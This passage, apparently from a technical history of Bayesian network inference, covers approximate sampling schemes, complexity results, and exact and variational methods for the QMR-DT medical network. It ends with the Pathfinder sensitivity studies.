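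The program can also get stuck in diagnosis. In another of Chin and Cooper's networks, two rare causes can each explain the same observed effect. The program changes one variable at a time, so to switch explanations it has to go through an improbable combination in which both chains of causes are partly active. It stays with one explanation for about 100 passes. Logic sampling does better here, since one sample in 25 matches the evidence.

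Shachter and Peot compared the methods on two small networks with loops. One is a textbook example about cancer, and the other contains AND and OR nodes. They gave each method the same number of random draws and averaged the results over 25 runs. The error measure in the table gives more weight to an error of a given size when the true probability is near 0 or 1.

| Network and evidence | Logic sampling | Likelihood weighting | Straight simulation |
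|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, no evidence | 0.058 | 0.056 | 0.122 |
| Cancer, severe headaches without coma | 0.094 | 0.049 | 0.078 |
| AND/OR, no evidence | 0.059 | 0.062 | 0.543 |
| AND/OR, one variable observed | 0.063 | 0.043 | 0.271 |

In the last row, the average error of straight simulation rose to 0.433 even with four times as many draws, and it varied widely between runs. Likelihood weighting did well throughout, but these networks are too small for the evidence to be very improbable. *Adaptive Importance Sampling in Bayesian Networks* describes a later test on three large practical networks where likelihood weighting converged poorly. The test included a method that learned during the run which values to draw more often, and this usually improved convergence more than a hundredfold.

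### A simulation with a promised error

None of these methods came with a statement of how long to run them. Chavez and Cooper set out to supply one with BN-RAS, a randomised approximation scheme. The user chooses an error and a failure probability, and the program computes from the network how much simulation will achieve them. It works as follows:

1. Set the observed variables to their observed values and the others to random values.
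2. With probability 1/2, do nothing. Otherwise, pick one unobserved variable at random and redraw it given its Markov blanket.
3. After $t$ repetitions of step 2, record the values as one trial and discard everything in between.
4. Start again from step 1 until there are $N$ trials.

Each repetition of step 2 is a transition of a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its current one. Straight simulation is also a Markov chain, but it visits the variables in a fixed order, which makes it hard to analyse. Picking variables at random makes the chain look the same forwards and backwards in time, and the pauses stop it from cycling. Chavez and Cooper could then use a theorem by Mark Jerrum and Alistair Sinclair. It relates the chain's speed to its conductance $\Phi$, roughly the lowest rate at which the chain leaves any set of states that holds at most half the probability.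 After $t$ transitions, the relative error in the probability of any state is at most

$$\frac{(1-\Phi^2/2)^t}{\Pi}$$

where $\Pi$ is the probability of the least likely state. Chavez and Cooper argued that $\Phi$ is at least a fixed fraction of $p_0$, the smallest transition probability in the chain. In Chavez and Cooper (1989), in *An Empirical Evaluation of a Randomized Algorithm for Probabilistic Inference*, this gives

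$$t \ge \frac{\log\gamma + \log\Pi}{\log(1-p_0^2/8)}$$

transitions per trial, where $\gamma$ is the relative error the user will accept in the chain's distribution. The 1990 journal version has 32 in place of 8, which makes $t$ about four times as large.

For small $p_0$, the bound grows as $1/p_0^2$. In the two-variable network, the unlikely change has probability 0.001, and the pauses halve this, so $p_0$ is 0.0005. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the formula requires 316,911,596 transitions per trial, although the chain crosses from one side to the other about once in 4,000 transitions.

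BN-RAS does much worse on ALARM, the 37-variable anaesthesia network. To guarantee a relative error of 0.1, with $\gamma$ and the failure probability also at 0.1, it needs 13,307,782 trials of 256,573,353,901 transitions each. At a billion transitions a second, this would take 108 years. Accepting an absolute error of 0.1 instead reduces the number of trials to 1,332, but each trial is just as long.

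Chavez and Cooper ran the program on ALARM and compared its answers with exact ones from Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter's method. With about 100 trials of 5,000 to 20,000 transitions each, or at most two million transitions in all, the average error over the variables was close to zero. Comparing this total with the bound slightly favors the program, since a small average error is a weaker requirement than a small relative error for every variable, but most of the gap arises because the bound is pessimistic. The error depended almost entirely on the length of the trials, and running more trials of the same length hardly reduced it.

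BN-RAS was no more accurate than straight simulation on ALARM. On the two-variable network, it reached the correct answer almost at once, while straight simulation oscillated. But the correct answer is 0.5, which random starting values would give without simulation, so this result is little evidence that BN-RAS works better. Chavez and Cooper themselves warn that restarting at random doesn't reliably speed up convergence.

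The proof also has a gap. To bound the conductance, Chavez and Cooper count the paths out of a set of states, and the count treats all states as equally probable. In *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks*, Dagum and Chavez (1993) constructed networks in which almost all the probability lies on two groups of states, one with most variables true and one with most variables false. Each single change is reasonably likely, with $p_0$ shrinking only in proportion to $1/n$, but the chain has to pass through very improbable states to get from one group to the other, so its conductance falls exponentially with $n$. Dagum and Chavez call the earlier bound suboptimal, but their construction contradicts it, because it shows that a large enough $p_0$ doesn't guarantee a fast chain.

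Their own version replaces the missing quantity with the dependence value $D$. Each variable with unobserved parents contributes the largest factor by which those parents can change the probability of either of its values, and $D$ is the product of these factors. The running time grows as $D^4$. Improbable evidence does not weaken this guarantee, and extra observations can even improve it by leaving fewer parents unobserved. But few networks have a small $D$. On the bearing network without evidence, the factors are 8 for vibration, 3.5 for heat and 95 for shutdown, so $D$ is 2,660 and $D^4$ is about 50 trillion. For the running time to stay polynomial as networks grow, nearly all the variables have to be almost independent of their unobserved parents, and few experts would draw such a network.

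### Absolute and relative error

An estimate $\phi$ of a probability $p$ has absolute error at most $\varepsilon$ if it lies between $p-\varepsilon$ and $p+\varepsilon$. It has relative error at most $\varepsilon$ if it lies between $p(1-\varepsilon)$ and $p(1+\varepsilon)$. For a disease with probability 0.001, an estimate of zero has an absolute error of only 0.001 but a relative error of 100 percent.

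The distinction explains why evidence causes trouble for sampling. A conditional probability is a ratio, $\Pr(x, e)/\Pr(e)$, and logic sampling can estimate both parts to within 0.01 in any network. But if $\Pr(e)$ is one in a million, both estimates will probably be zero, and their ratio is undefined. In their 1996 paper *Optimal Monte Carlo Estimation of Belief Network Inference*, Pradhan and Dagum (2013) point out that relative estimates of the two parts do give a relative estimate of the ratio.

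A small relative error is hard to guarantee even without evidence. In Cooper's network of coins and logic gates, the formula is satisfiable exactly when the final node Y has a probability above zero. An estimate with a relative error below 1 is zero only when the true probability is zero, and so it is enough to decide satisfiability.

### Why approximation is hard with evidence

Without evidence, absolute error was easier to limit, since 18,400 samples were enough. In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that, with evidence, approximating a conditional probability to within any fixed absolute error below 1/2 is NP-hard.

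The proof uses Cooper's network again, this time with the evidence that Y is true. Because the coins are fair, every solution of the formula is equally probable given this evidence, so the probability that variable $a$ is true is the share of solutions in which $a$ is true. Suppose a program estimates this probability with an error below 1/2.

- If the estimate is above 1/2, the true probability cannot be 0. At least one solution has $a$ true, so we fix $a$ as true.
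- If the estimate is 1/2 or less, the true probability cannot be 1. At least one solution has $a$ false, so we fix $a$ as false.

Either way, the formula still has a solution. We substitute the value of $a$ into the formula, build the network for what remains and ask about the next variable. After one question per variable, we have a complete assignment, and we check whether it satisfies the original formula. The procedure finds a solution if one exists. Otherwise, the evidence is impossible and the estimates are meaningless, but the assignment fails the final check, which shows that the formula has no solution.

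The two-clause formula from the previous section, $(a \lor b \lor c) \land (\lnot a \lor \lnot b \lor c)$, has six solutions, and $a$ is true in three of them. A program with errors of up to 0.4 may estimate the probability that $a$ is true as anything from 0.1 to 0.9. If it returns 0.2, we make $a$ false. Among the three remaining solutions, $b$ is true in two, but the program may still return 0.3, in which case we make $b$ false. Only one solution is left, with $c$ true, and the program has to return at least 0.6, so we make $c$ true and reach a solution despite the poor estimates.

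The theorem cannot be extended to errors of 0.5 or more, because a program that always answers 0.5 is never off by more than 0.5. So unless P = NP, no fast program can guarantee a smaller worst-case error than one that ignores the network. This is true even when Y is the only observed variable.

Sampling programs are randomised and may occasionally fail, so Dagum and Luby treated them separately. The relevant class is RP, which contains the yes/no problems for which some fast randomised program always outputs "no" when the right answer is "no", and outputs "yes" with probability at least 1/2 when the right answer is "yes". Suppose a fast sampler achieves an absolute error below 1/2 with high probability. If we run it several times for each question and take the median, we can make the chance of a bad estimate less than $1/(2n)$. All $n$ estimates are then good with probability at least 1/2,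 in which case we find a solution if there is one. We check the assignment, so we never answer "yes" for a formula without a solution. Satisfiability would therefore be in RP, and so would every problem in NP. Huggins explains that theorists doubt this because they believe that RP equals P and that P does not equal NP.

Roth proved that even very rough approximate counting is NP-hard for several restricted kinds of formula. Huggins also credits him with proving that relative approximation is #P-complete, as hard as exact counting, but this is almost certainly too strong. Larry Stockmeyer showed in the 1980s that a randomised program that could solve any NP problem in a single step could also approximate any count in #P to within a small relative error. Approximate inference is therefore probably easier than exact inference, but still impractical in the worst case.

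### A guarantee for networks without extreme probabilities

The proof relies on logic gates that are almost never wrong. With 50 coins, a single solution has a probability of $2^{-50}$, so if gates failed one time in a hundred, their errors would be far more likely than the solution. Dagum and Luby (1997) proved in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference* that a fast approximation exists when there are no such extreme probabilities.

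They measure extremity by the local variance bound, $\Gamma$. For each value of each variable, they divide the largest probability of that value over all combinations of the parents' values by the smallest. $\Gamma$ is the largest of these ratios in the network. In the bearing network it is 95, because a shutdown has probability 0.95 with both vibration and heat and 0.01 with neither. A small probability does not raise $\Gamma$ if it stays about the same for every combination of the parents' values, so a rare disease without parents has a ratio of 1.

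Their algorithm, called bounded variance, is a form of likelihood weighting with two changes. First, it estimates $\Pr(e)$ and $\Pr(x,e)$ in separate runs, and in the run for $\Pr(x,e)$ it fixes the variable of interest as well as the evidence. In the example with the rare fault, it sets the fault to "present" and includes the 0.001 in the weight, so it doesn't have to keep sampling until the fault occurs.

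The second change is a rule for when to stop. The program divides each weight by the largest value that the tables allow, which gives a score between 0 and 1. It adds up the scores until their total reaches

$$\frac{4(e-2)(1+\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

where $e$ is here the base of natural logarithms, 2.718. The average score, multiplied back up, then has a relative error of at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. With both set to 0.05, the target is about 4,450. On the bearing network after a shutdown, the average score is 0.23 in the first run and 0.79 in the second, so the two runs take about 19,000 and 5,700 samples. Each result is within 5 percent, so their ratio, the probability of wear, is within about 10 percent. The example with the alarm takes about four million samples, nearly all of them in the first run, because most scores are close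 to zero until the fault turns up.

No score can be lower than $1/\Gamma^k$, where $k$ is the number of variables the program has fixed, so a run needs at most about $4{,}450 \times \Gamma^k$ samples. If $k$ stays below a fixed bound and $\Gamma$ grows no faster than a power of the network's size, the running time is polynomial. Pradhan and Dagum add that only the ratios of the evidence and the variables of interest matter, so the rest of the network may contain any probabilities, including zeros.

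The limit on the number of observations is essential, because enough of the mild tests from the last section make approximation hard too. Each test is positive with probability 0.6 for a true clause and 0.4 for a false one. If each clause of a formula with $n$ variables has $3n$ such tests and all of them come out positive, an assignment that breaks even one clause is less likely than a solution by a factor of at least $1.5^{3n}$, or about $3.4^n$. There are only $2^n$ assignments, so if the formula has any solutions, they hold nearly all the probability, and the procedure of fixing one variable at a time works as before.

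Dagum and Luby also made their algorithm deterministic by replacing the random draws with the output of a pseudorandom generator. The deterministic version takes at most about $2^{(\log n)^d}$ steps, where $d$ grows with the depth of the network. For a fixed depth, this bound is more than polynomial but less than exponential.

Pradhan and Dagum tested the bounded-variance algorithm on a medical network of 146 variables, small enough for exact inference. They generated 65 cases from the network itself, each with 1 to 91 findings, and estimated the probability of one disease. They asked for 5 percent accuracy but stopped each run after 50,000 rounds.

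| | Bounded variance | Likelihood weighting, 50,000 samples | Likelihood weighting, 100,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean relative error | 2.1% | 30.0% | 16.7% |
| Cases with an error above 5% | 11% | 79% | 73% |
| Mean time in seconds | 29 | 22 | 41 |

The average case had more than 34 findings, so $\Gamma^k$ would have given a useless bound, and the algorithm did far better than its worst case. The share of the required run it completed also helped identify unreliable answers. In all but one of the cases with an error above 5 percent, it had completed less than 30 percent of that run when it reached the limit. Ordinary likelihood weighting provides no such warning. The advantage would shrink for a user who wanted every probability in the network, since each variable of interest may need its own samples. Real patients may also have findings to which the model assigns a lower probability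 than those it generates.

The stopping rule can require more samples than necessary, because the largest weight the tables allow may never occur. According to *Confidence Inference in Bayesian Networks* (2013), the true maximum can be several orders of magnitude lower, and finding it amounts to searching for the best explanation, which is NP-hard.

MAP is still hard to find when extreme probabilities are excluded, as Park and Darwiche showed for probabilities close to one half. Abdelbar, Hedetniemi and Hedetniemi proved in *Complexity of approximating MAPs for belief networks with bounded probabilities* that approximating it also remains NP-hard when all probabilities lie within fixed bounds.

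### Which expert networks meet the condition

To find out whether the guarantee is useful for a particular question, the builder of a network can multiply together the ratios for the observed values, then multiply the result by 4,450 to get a sufficient number of samples. If the engineer has felt vibration and heat, the ratios are 8 and 3.5, and 125,000 samples are always enough. The guarantee is also useful for any network with a few observations that depend only weakly on their causes, however many variables it has and however complex its loops. The clique tree might fail on such networks.

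Diagnostic networks often break the condition, because experts value findings that almost never occur without a particular cause. The alarm that sounds falsely one time in 10,000 has a ratio of 9,900, and two such alarms have a combined ratio of nearly a hundred million. A probability of zero makes the ratio infinite if the same value is possible under other conditions, and Nathwani gave Pathfinder many zeros. Observed logic gates have the same effect. In the version of QMR-DT without leaks, a patient with no disease cannot have a positive finding, so every positive finding has an infinite ratio. A leak of 0.001 makes a finding's ratio finite, but it may still be close to 1,000. For a patient with twenty such findings, the guarantee could require more than $10^{60}$ samples.

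A sampler may still do well on these networks, as it did on ALARM, but the user cannot be sure of this in advance. For QMR-DT, researchers tried exact methods that exploit the noisy-OR, and later variational methods and message passing that ignores the network's loops.

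## Computing with a network of 600 diseases, 1989 to 1999

In the 1990s QMR-DT, the Stanford network for internal medicine, became a standard test for inference methods. Its builders expected inference to be difficult. In *Probabilistic Diagnosis Using a Reformulation of the INTERNIST-1/QMR Knowledge Base* (1991), Shwe, Middleton and colleagues say they chose QMR partly for the challenge of its size. They also refused to assume that each patient has only one disease.

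General exact methods are impractical for this network. Shwe and Cooper calculated that summing over every combination of 534 diseases would take more than $10^{144}$ years at 100 billion multiplications a second. A clique tree doesn't help much, because some findings have 150 possible causes, and joining a finding's parents puts all of them in one clique. In their 1999 paper *Variational Probabilistic Inference and the QMR-DT Network*, Jaakkola and Jordan (2011) found that, over a set of difficult patient cases, the median largest clique had 151.5 variables and the median loop cutset had 106.5. Researchers therefore turned to methods that exploit the network's two-layer structure, its independent diseases, and its use of a noisy-OR for every finding.

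### Quickscore

The first such method came from Heckerman (2013), in *A Tractable Inference Algorithm for Diagnosing Multiple Diseases*, which dates from 1989. Let $r_i$ be the prior probability of disease $i$, and $c_{ij}$ the probability that disease $i$, when present, causes finding $j$. Under the noisy-OR, the probability that all the findings in a set $A$ are absent is

$$N(A) = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\Big[(1-r_i) + r_i\prod_{j\in A}(1-c_{ij})\Big]$$

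Multiplying out the $n$ brackets would give one term for each of the $2^n$ combinations of diseases, so this product equals the naive sum. The program instead computes the value of each bracket, 600 of them for 600 diseases, and multiplies the results.

Positive findings don't factor in this way. The probability that a finding is present is one minus the probability that it is absent, and a product of $m$ such differences has $2^m$ terms. If the findings in $P$ are present and those in $A$ are absent, then

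$$\Pr(P \text{ present}, A \text{ absent}) = \sum_{S\subseteq P}(-1)^{|S|}\,N(S\cup A)$$

Suppose there are two diseases with prior probabilities 0.1 and 0.2, and the patient has two positive findings. The diseases cause the first finding with probabilities 0.8 and 0.5, and the second with probabilities 0.6 and 0.3.

| Findings taken as absent | Sign | Probability | Probability given disease 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
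| neither | + | 1 | 1 |
| first | − | (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2)(0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.828 | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 |
| second | − | (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4)(0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.8836 | 0.4 × 0.94 = 0.376 |
| both | + | (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.08)(0.8 + 0.2 × 0.35) = 0.78996 | 0.08 × 0.87 = 0.0696 |
| Signed sum | | 0.07836 | 0.5136 |

The probability of disease 1 given both findings is 0.1 × 0.5136 / 0.07836, or about 0.655. (The paper leaves out the multiplication by the prior, 0.1, and treats the sum in the last column as a joint probability.) Quickscore saves no work in this example, since two diseases have only four combinations, but with 600 diseases, two positive findings would still need only four terms.

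Each additional positive finding doubles quickscore's running time. On a Macintosh II, it usually handled nine positive findings in under a minute, so 15 minutes would be enough for about 13. But when Heckerman ran it on a library of 400 test cases, only 25 percent took 15 minutes or less.

Faster computers made little difference. Jaakkola and Jordan used 48 cases from clinicopathological conferences, at which physicians discuss a difficult patient and a pathologist reveals the diagnosis. The cases have a median of 36 positive findings and a maximum of 61. Jaakkola and Jordan estimated that quickscore would take an average of 50 years per case, but the times vary too widely for the average to describe a typical case. Extrapolating from the paper's timings on the smallest cases gives about six weeks for a case with 36 positive findings and nearly four million years for the one with 61.

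Quickscore also loses numerical precision, because it adds and subtracts large terms that almost cancel. In the example, four terms near 1 add and subtract to 0.078. With many positive findings, the result can be smaller than the rounding errors. Jaakkola and Jordan began to see this problem at about 16 positive findings.

### Better factorisations

Quickscore multiplies out every positive finding, which is unnecessary if some of them have no causes in common. Suppose diseases 1 and 2 can cause finding 1, diseases 2 and 3 can cause finding 2, and diseases 3 and 4 can cause finding 3. Once the program has multiplied out finding 2, each of the two resulting terms splits into a part about diseases 1 and 2 and a part about diseases 3 and 4, which it can compute separately.

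D'Ambrosio (2013), in *Symbolic Probabilistic Inference in large BN2O networks*, applied this idea to QMR-DT in 1994. The program multiplies out the finding with the most possible causes, checks whether the rest have separated, and repeats. In one case with 17 positive findings to process, it multiplied out six, one separated on its own, and the other ten fell into groups of five, four and one. This reduced the computation by a factor of about 64. In other cases the findings never separated.

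D'Ambrosio tested the program on ten conference cases and ten easier teaching cases from *Scientific American Medicine*. It finished eight of the teaching cases within the time limit but only one of the conference cases. D'Ambrosio concluded that QMR-DT was "at the very limit of current capability for exact computation".

The findings that take the most computation to process are often the least informative, since a finding that 150 diseases can cause does little to distinguish between them. D'Ambrosio therefore also tried processing the findings with few causes first and stopping early. In eight of the ten conference cases, the disease that ended up ranked first had reached that rank by the fifth positive finding and stayed there. This result is only suggestive, because in nine of the cases the final ranking also came from an incomplete calculation. In the one case that the program finished,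 the leading disease's probability still changed by 0.6 after it first reached the top rank.

Another way to avoid the enormous cliques is to rewrite the noisy-OR itself. For a positive finding, let $t_i$ be $1-c_i$ if disease $i$ is present and 1 if it is absent. Takikawa and D'Ambrosio (2013), in *Multiplicative Factorization of Noisy-Max*, add a hidden variable $h$ with two values and use the identity

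$$1-\prod_i t_i = \sum_{h\in\{0,1\}} s(h)\prod_i t_i^{\,h}, \qquad s(0)=1,\; s(1)=-1$$

Each factor $t_i^{\,h}$ involves only $h$ and one disease, so the program no longer has to join all the causes of a finding. Inference only adds and multiplies table entries, so it works just as well with negative entries like the −1, even though they are not probabilities. Standard software can then sum out diseases and hidden variables in whatever order requires the least computation.

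This 1999 method solved all 16 teaching cases that the paper reports. Quickscore needed more than two million multiplications in six of the first ten cases, D'Ambrosio's earlier program in three, and the new method in one. The hardest case had 26 positive findings and took the new method 53 million multiplications, while quickscore would have needed roughly 40 billion. But finding a good order was slow. The paper lists 43 to 450 minutes of computing time per case, far more than the multiplications alone would take. It reports no results for the conference cases.

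The same factorisation worked on CPCS, the 422-variable medical network that had been too big for Lin and Druzdzel's workstation. Takikawa and D'Ambrosio computed the probability of each variable, with no evidence entered, in under four seconds.

### Sampling

For conference cases with about 50 positive findings, Shwe and Cooper used likelihood weighting. The basic version draws each disease with its prior probability, so many of its samples contain no disease at all. In their first case, the joint probability of having no disease and all the observed findings was about $10^{-130}$. The best combinations of diseases reached $10^{-44}$. (The first figure is above zero, so the program must have used leaks, although the paper's formula has none.)

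To find the better combinations, Shwe and Cooper added three refinements. The program starts with a list of likely diseases from a quick calculation that assumes the patient has only one disease. As it runs, it more often draws diseases that it has so far estimated to be probable, and adjusts the sample weights to compensate. For every disease, it also divides each sample's weight between "present" and "absent" according to how probable each is given the rest of the sample.

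They ran each version for 16 hours on a Macintosh IIci and compared its probabilities for the 20 leading diseases with those from a 64-hour run of the full method.

| Version | Correlation, case 1 | Correlation, case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All three refinements | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Without the initial list | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Without dividing the weights | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Without adjusting the draws | 0.14 | 0.54 |

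The high correlations show that the method gives repeatable answers on these two cases, but the answers could still be wrong, because the reference run used the same method and could have missed the same combinations.

### Search with bounds

Max Henrion's search algorithm, TopN, looks directly for the most probable combinations of diseases. Computing the exact probability of a combination requires the full sum, but the ratio of two combinations' probabilities is easy to compute. TopN starts with no diseases and adds one at a time. Henrion proved that a disease explains less as the combination grows, because other diseases already account for some of the findings. If adding a disease to a combination doesn't make it more probable, adding it to any larger combination that contains the first won't either, so the search can ignore that disease when extending the combination.

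The program then bounds the contribution of all the combinations it has not examined. In the small example, disease 1 alone produces both findings with joint probability 0.0384, and disease 2 alone does so with probability 0.0270. The remaining combination, both diseases together, can contribute at most its prior probability, 0.02. The probability of disease 1 therefore lies between 0.0384 / 0.0654 and 0.0584 / 0.0854, or about 0.59 and 0.68. The exact answer is 0.655.

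On 12 teaching cases with 6 to 14 positive findings, TopN took an average of 18 seconds, while the sampler took an average of 94 minutes on a machine about three times as fast. TopN's best estimates were typically within about one percentage point of quickscore's exact answers. TopN's guaranteed bounds were much wider, because the combinations it had not examined could have held up to 31 percent of the probability on average, and nearly all of it in some cases.

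TopN is efficient only if a few small combinations of diseases hold most of the probability. Henrion expected combinations of more than five or six to be negligible, but Shwe and Cooper's most probable samples contained about ten diseases in cases where the true diagnoses had five and three. They suspected that the noisy-OR was responsible but had not yet found the reason. A search limited to small combinations could miss most of the probability in such cases. Jaakkola and Jordan point out that quickscore could already handle the cases on which Henrion tested TopN.

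### Variational bounds

Jaakkola and Jordan replaced the probabilities of some positive findings with simpler expressions that take as little computation as those of negative findings. For a given finding, let $\theta_i = -\ln(1-c_i)$, and let $x$ be the sum of $\theta_i over the diseases that are present, plus a constant for the leak. The finding is absent with probability $e^{-x}$, which is a product with one factor per disease. It is present with probability $1-e^{-x}$, which does not factor this way.

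The logarithm of $1-e^{-x}$ is a concave function of $x$, so each of its tangent lines lies on or above the curve. For a tangent with slope $\xi$, this gives

$$1-e^{-x} \;\le\; e^{\,\xi x - g(\xi)}, \qquad g(\xi) = (\xi+1)\ln(\xi+1)-\xi\ln\xi$$

The right-hand side is again a product with one factor per disease. For the first finding in the example, a slope of 0.25 gives a constant of 0.535, which the program multiplies by 1.495 if disease 1 is present and by 1.189 if disease 2 is present.

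| Diseases present | True probability of the finding | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0.535 |
| disease 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| disease 2 | 0.5 | 0.636 |
| both | 0.9 | 0.951 |

The bound is exact where the tangent touches the curve and can be poor elsewhere. The tangent's slope is called a variational parameter, and the program sets the slopes to minimize the upper bound on the probability of all the findings. A different inequality gives lower bounds that also factor over the diseases.

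The program first simplifies every finding, then measures how much the bound would improve if it restored each one to its exact form. It restores the 8, 12 or 16 findings that would improve it most and runs quickscore on those. It then reads off the probability of each disease from the resulting approximate network. These probabilities are estimates, though a further calculation can give guaranteed upper and lower bounds on each.

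Only four of the 48 conference cases had 20 or fewer positive findings, few enough for an exact answer. On these, Jaakkola and Jordan report that quickscore took an average of 26.9 seconds, while the variational method took 0.85 seconds with 12 findings treated exactly and 0.11 seconds with eight. Even with eight, the top 23 diseases on the approximate list would include all of the 20 most probable. If the program ignored the other findings instead of simplifying them, the list would need more than 50 diseases to include those 20.

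The remaining 44 cases had no exact answers. Jaakkola and Jordan reimplemented Shwe and Cooper's sampler and ran it twice on every case, with 400,000 samples per run. The two runs often disagreed, and many of their estimates for the probability of the findings were well outside the variational bounds. This makes Shwe and Cooper's good results on two cases look less representative. In 24 cases, both runs gave estimates approximately within the bounds and also agreed on the diseases, so Jaakkola and Jordan used those runs in place of exact answers.

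On those 24 cases, finding the 20 most probable diseases required the top 30 from the variational method's list, which took 0.29 seconds to compute, or the top 70 from the list of a sampler that ran for 8.83 seconds. The comparison leaves out half of the cases, and it somewhat favours the variational method because that method's bounds determined which cases were included.

The guaranteed bounds on the probabilities of individual diseases were less useful. Over all 48 cases, about a third of the bounds were tight and nearly half excluded almost nothing. Jaakkola and Jordan attributed much of the looseness to quickscore's loss of precision, which prevented them from treating more findings exactly.

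### Message passing that ignores the loops

Pearl's message passing can give wrong answers on a network with loops, as it did on the engineer's bearing network. Researchers became more interested in using it on such networks in the 1990s because of turbo codes, a very successful kind of error-correcting code whose decoding procedure turned out to be equivalent to message passing on a network with loops.

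In their 1999 paper *Loopy Belief Propagation for Approximate Inference*, Murphy, Weiss and Jordan (2013) tested the method on four networks to see whether its success extended beyond codes. In each round, every variable sends messages based on those it received in the previous round.

| Network | Result | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|
| PYRAMID, a layered network with random tables | converged | 10.2 |
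| toyQMR, a small random version of QMR-DT | converged | 8.65 |
| ALARM, the 37-variable anaesthesia network | converged | 14.55 |
| QMR-DT, four conference cases | oscillated in all four | none |

On the first three networks, the answers were close to the exact ones. On QMR-DT, the probability of nearly every disease jumped back and forth between two very different values, and the exact probability was not always between them.

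Murphy and colleagues suspected that the oscillation came from the prior probabilities, which are typically about one in a thousand in QMR-DT but were random numbers between 0 and 1 in toyQMR. When they made the priors in toyQMR small, it began to oscillate too. When they gave QMR-DT random priors between 0 and 1 and changed nothing else, all four cases converged to nearly correct answers. Low probabilities of a disease causing a finding also led to oscillation. Small priors and weak causal links both make positive findings improbable, so improbable evidence may have been the cause. To test this, they gave PYRAMID evidence that was unlikely under its probability tables, but it still converged. The experiments did not establish the mechanism behind the oscillation.

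Two simple repairs failed. The average of the two alternating values was usually far from the exact answer. Mixing each message with the previous one made three of the four cases converge, but some of the resulting probabilities were badly wrong. These errors weaken the paper's suggestion that a user could trust the method whenever it converges. The suggestion held in all the runs without mixing, but any values that are stable with mixing are also stable without it, so the original method can have stable values that are wrong.

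Message passing later worked better on a sparser medical network. Wemmenhove, Mooij and colleagues, in *Inference in the Promedas Medical Expert System* (2007), describe a network with about 2,000 diagnoses, 1,000 findings and 8,600 connections, whereas QMR-DT has 40,000 connections. The method converged for all 2,000 patients generated from the network. Most errors were small, but some probabilities were wrong by more than 0.3. A correction for the loops reduced the largest error in a sample of 150 patients from 0.275 to 0.023, though it took too long on some complex cases.

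### Which patients were hard

The difficulty of a case in QMR-DT depended mainly on how many positive findings it had and how many causes those findings shared. Between 1989 and 1999, better use of the noisy-OR made exact inference feasible for cases with up to 26 positive findings, but half the conference cases had 36 or more. For most of those patients, a physician could get a plausible ranking of diseases in seconds, though the guaranteed bounds were often too wide to confirm it.

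Even an exact answer from QMR-DT may be wrong for the patient. Morris (2013), in the 2001 paper *Recognition Networks for Approximate Inference in BN2O Networks*, estimates that a complete record of a patient drawn from the network would contain at least ten times as many negative findings as positive ones. In the test cases the two numbers are similar, because physicians look for abnormalities and record them. An unrecorded finding is therefore more likely to be negative than the network implies. Quickscore and the methods tested against it ignore unrecorded findings, so they miss this information.

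Morris built a similar network that includes the recording bias and trained a neural network on patients generated from it. The neural network estimates the probabilities of all the diseases in one pass. It performed well even when the assumed amount of bias was wrong, but its estimates come without guarantees.

Noisy-OR networks are still difficult to compute with. *Learning noisy-OR Bayesian Networks with Max-Product Belief Propagation* (2023) calls exact inference in them intractable and notes that most applications use variational methods. *ProbMedTOD* (2026), a dialogue system that takes a patient's medical history, gets exact probabilities from a noisy-OR network by assuming that one disease is chiefly responsible for the patient's condition. With $n$ diseases, it then has to compare only $n$ hypotheses instead of $2^n$ combinations. The builders of QMR-DT had rejected essentially the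 same assumption as unrealistic for internal medicine.

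## How precise the expert's numbers need to be, 1990 to 2024

QMR-DT's 40,000 link probabilities came from five answers by one physician, so many of them must have been wrong. From 1990, researchers argued about how much such errors matter. They already had some evidence that rough numbers were good enough. MYCIN usually reached the same diagnosis with its certainty factors switched off. Decision analysts also knew that once the inputs to a decision are about right, small changes to them rarely change the choice, an effect called the "flat maximum".

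### Noise in Pathfinder

In a 1990 paper, *A Sensitivity Analysis of Pathfinder*, Ng and Abramson (2013) looked for a flat maximum, a range over which changing the probabilities barely affects performance, in the lymph-node network that Heckerman had built from Nathwani's judgement. They tested the network on 60 "classic" cases with known diagnoses. With Nathwani's numbers, it ranked the correct disease first in 59 of them. With random conditional probabilities instead, it could hardly tell the diseases apart, so the graph was of little use without the expert's numbers.

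Ng and Abramson then went back to Nathwani's numbers, added a random error to each conditional probability, and rescaled the results to sum to 1. Errors with a standard deviation of only 0.005 reduced the share of correct diagnoses from 98 to 90 percent. This was alarming, because Nathwani could repeat a probability only roughly. Ng and Abramson took the result as a sign that his numbers were already very good.

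A year later, Ng and Abramson withdrew this conclusion in *A Sensitivity Analysis of Pathfinder: A Follow-up Study* (2013). They left every 0 and 1 unchanged and added the noise to the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, of the other probabilities before converting back to probabilities.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Correct diagnoses, noise added to the probability (1990) | Correct diagnoses, noise added to the log-odds (1991) |
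|---|---|---|
| none | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| 0.005 | 90.0% | 96.6% |
| 0.01 | 87.6% | 96.0% |
| 0.025 | 78.0% | 96.0% |
| 0.05 | 70.7% | 95.3% |
| 0.1 | 61.0% | 96.3% |
| 0.25 | 36.7% | 90.3% |

The rows are not directly comparable, because the same standard deviation means a much smaller error in the right-hand column. An error of 0.25 in the log-odds moves a probability of 0.5 by about 0.06 and a probability of 0.01 by less than 0.003. It is fairer to compare the 90.3 percent in the last row with the 70.7 percent at 0.05 in the middle column. The remaining gap suggests that most of the harm in 1990 came from errors at or near 0 and 1. Adding 0.005 to a probability of 0.001 makes the finding six times as likely, whereas the same addition barely changes a probability of 0.5.

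Ng and Abramson say that varying the zeros and ones was "undoubtedly a mistake", since these express certainty. That is reasonable only if the expert was right to be certain. Some of Nathwani's zeros in an earlier version of Pathfinder had ruled out the correct disease. The follow-up doesn't test for this kind of error.

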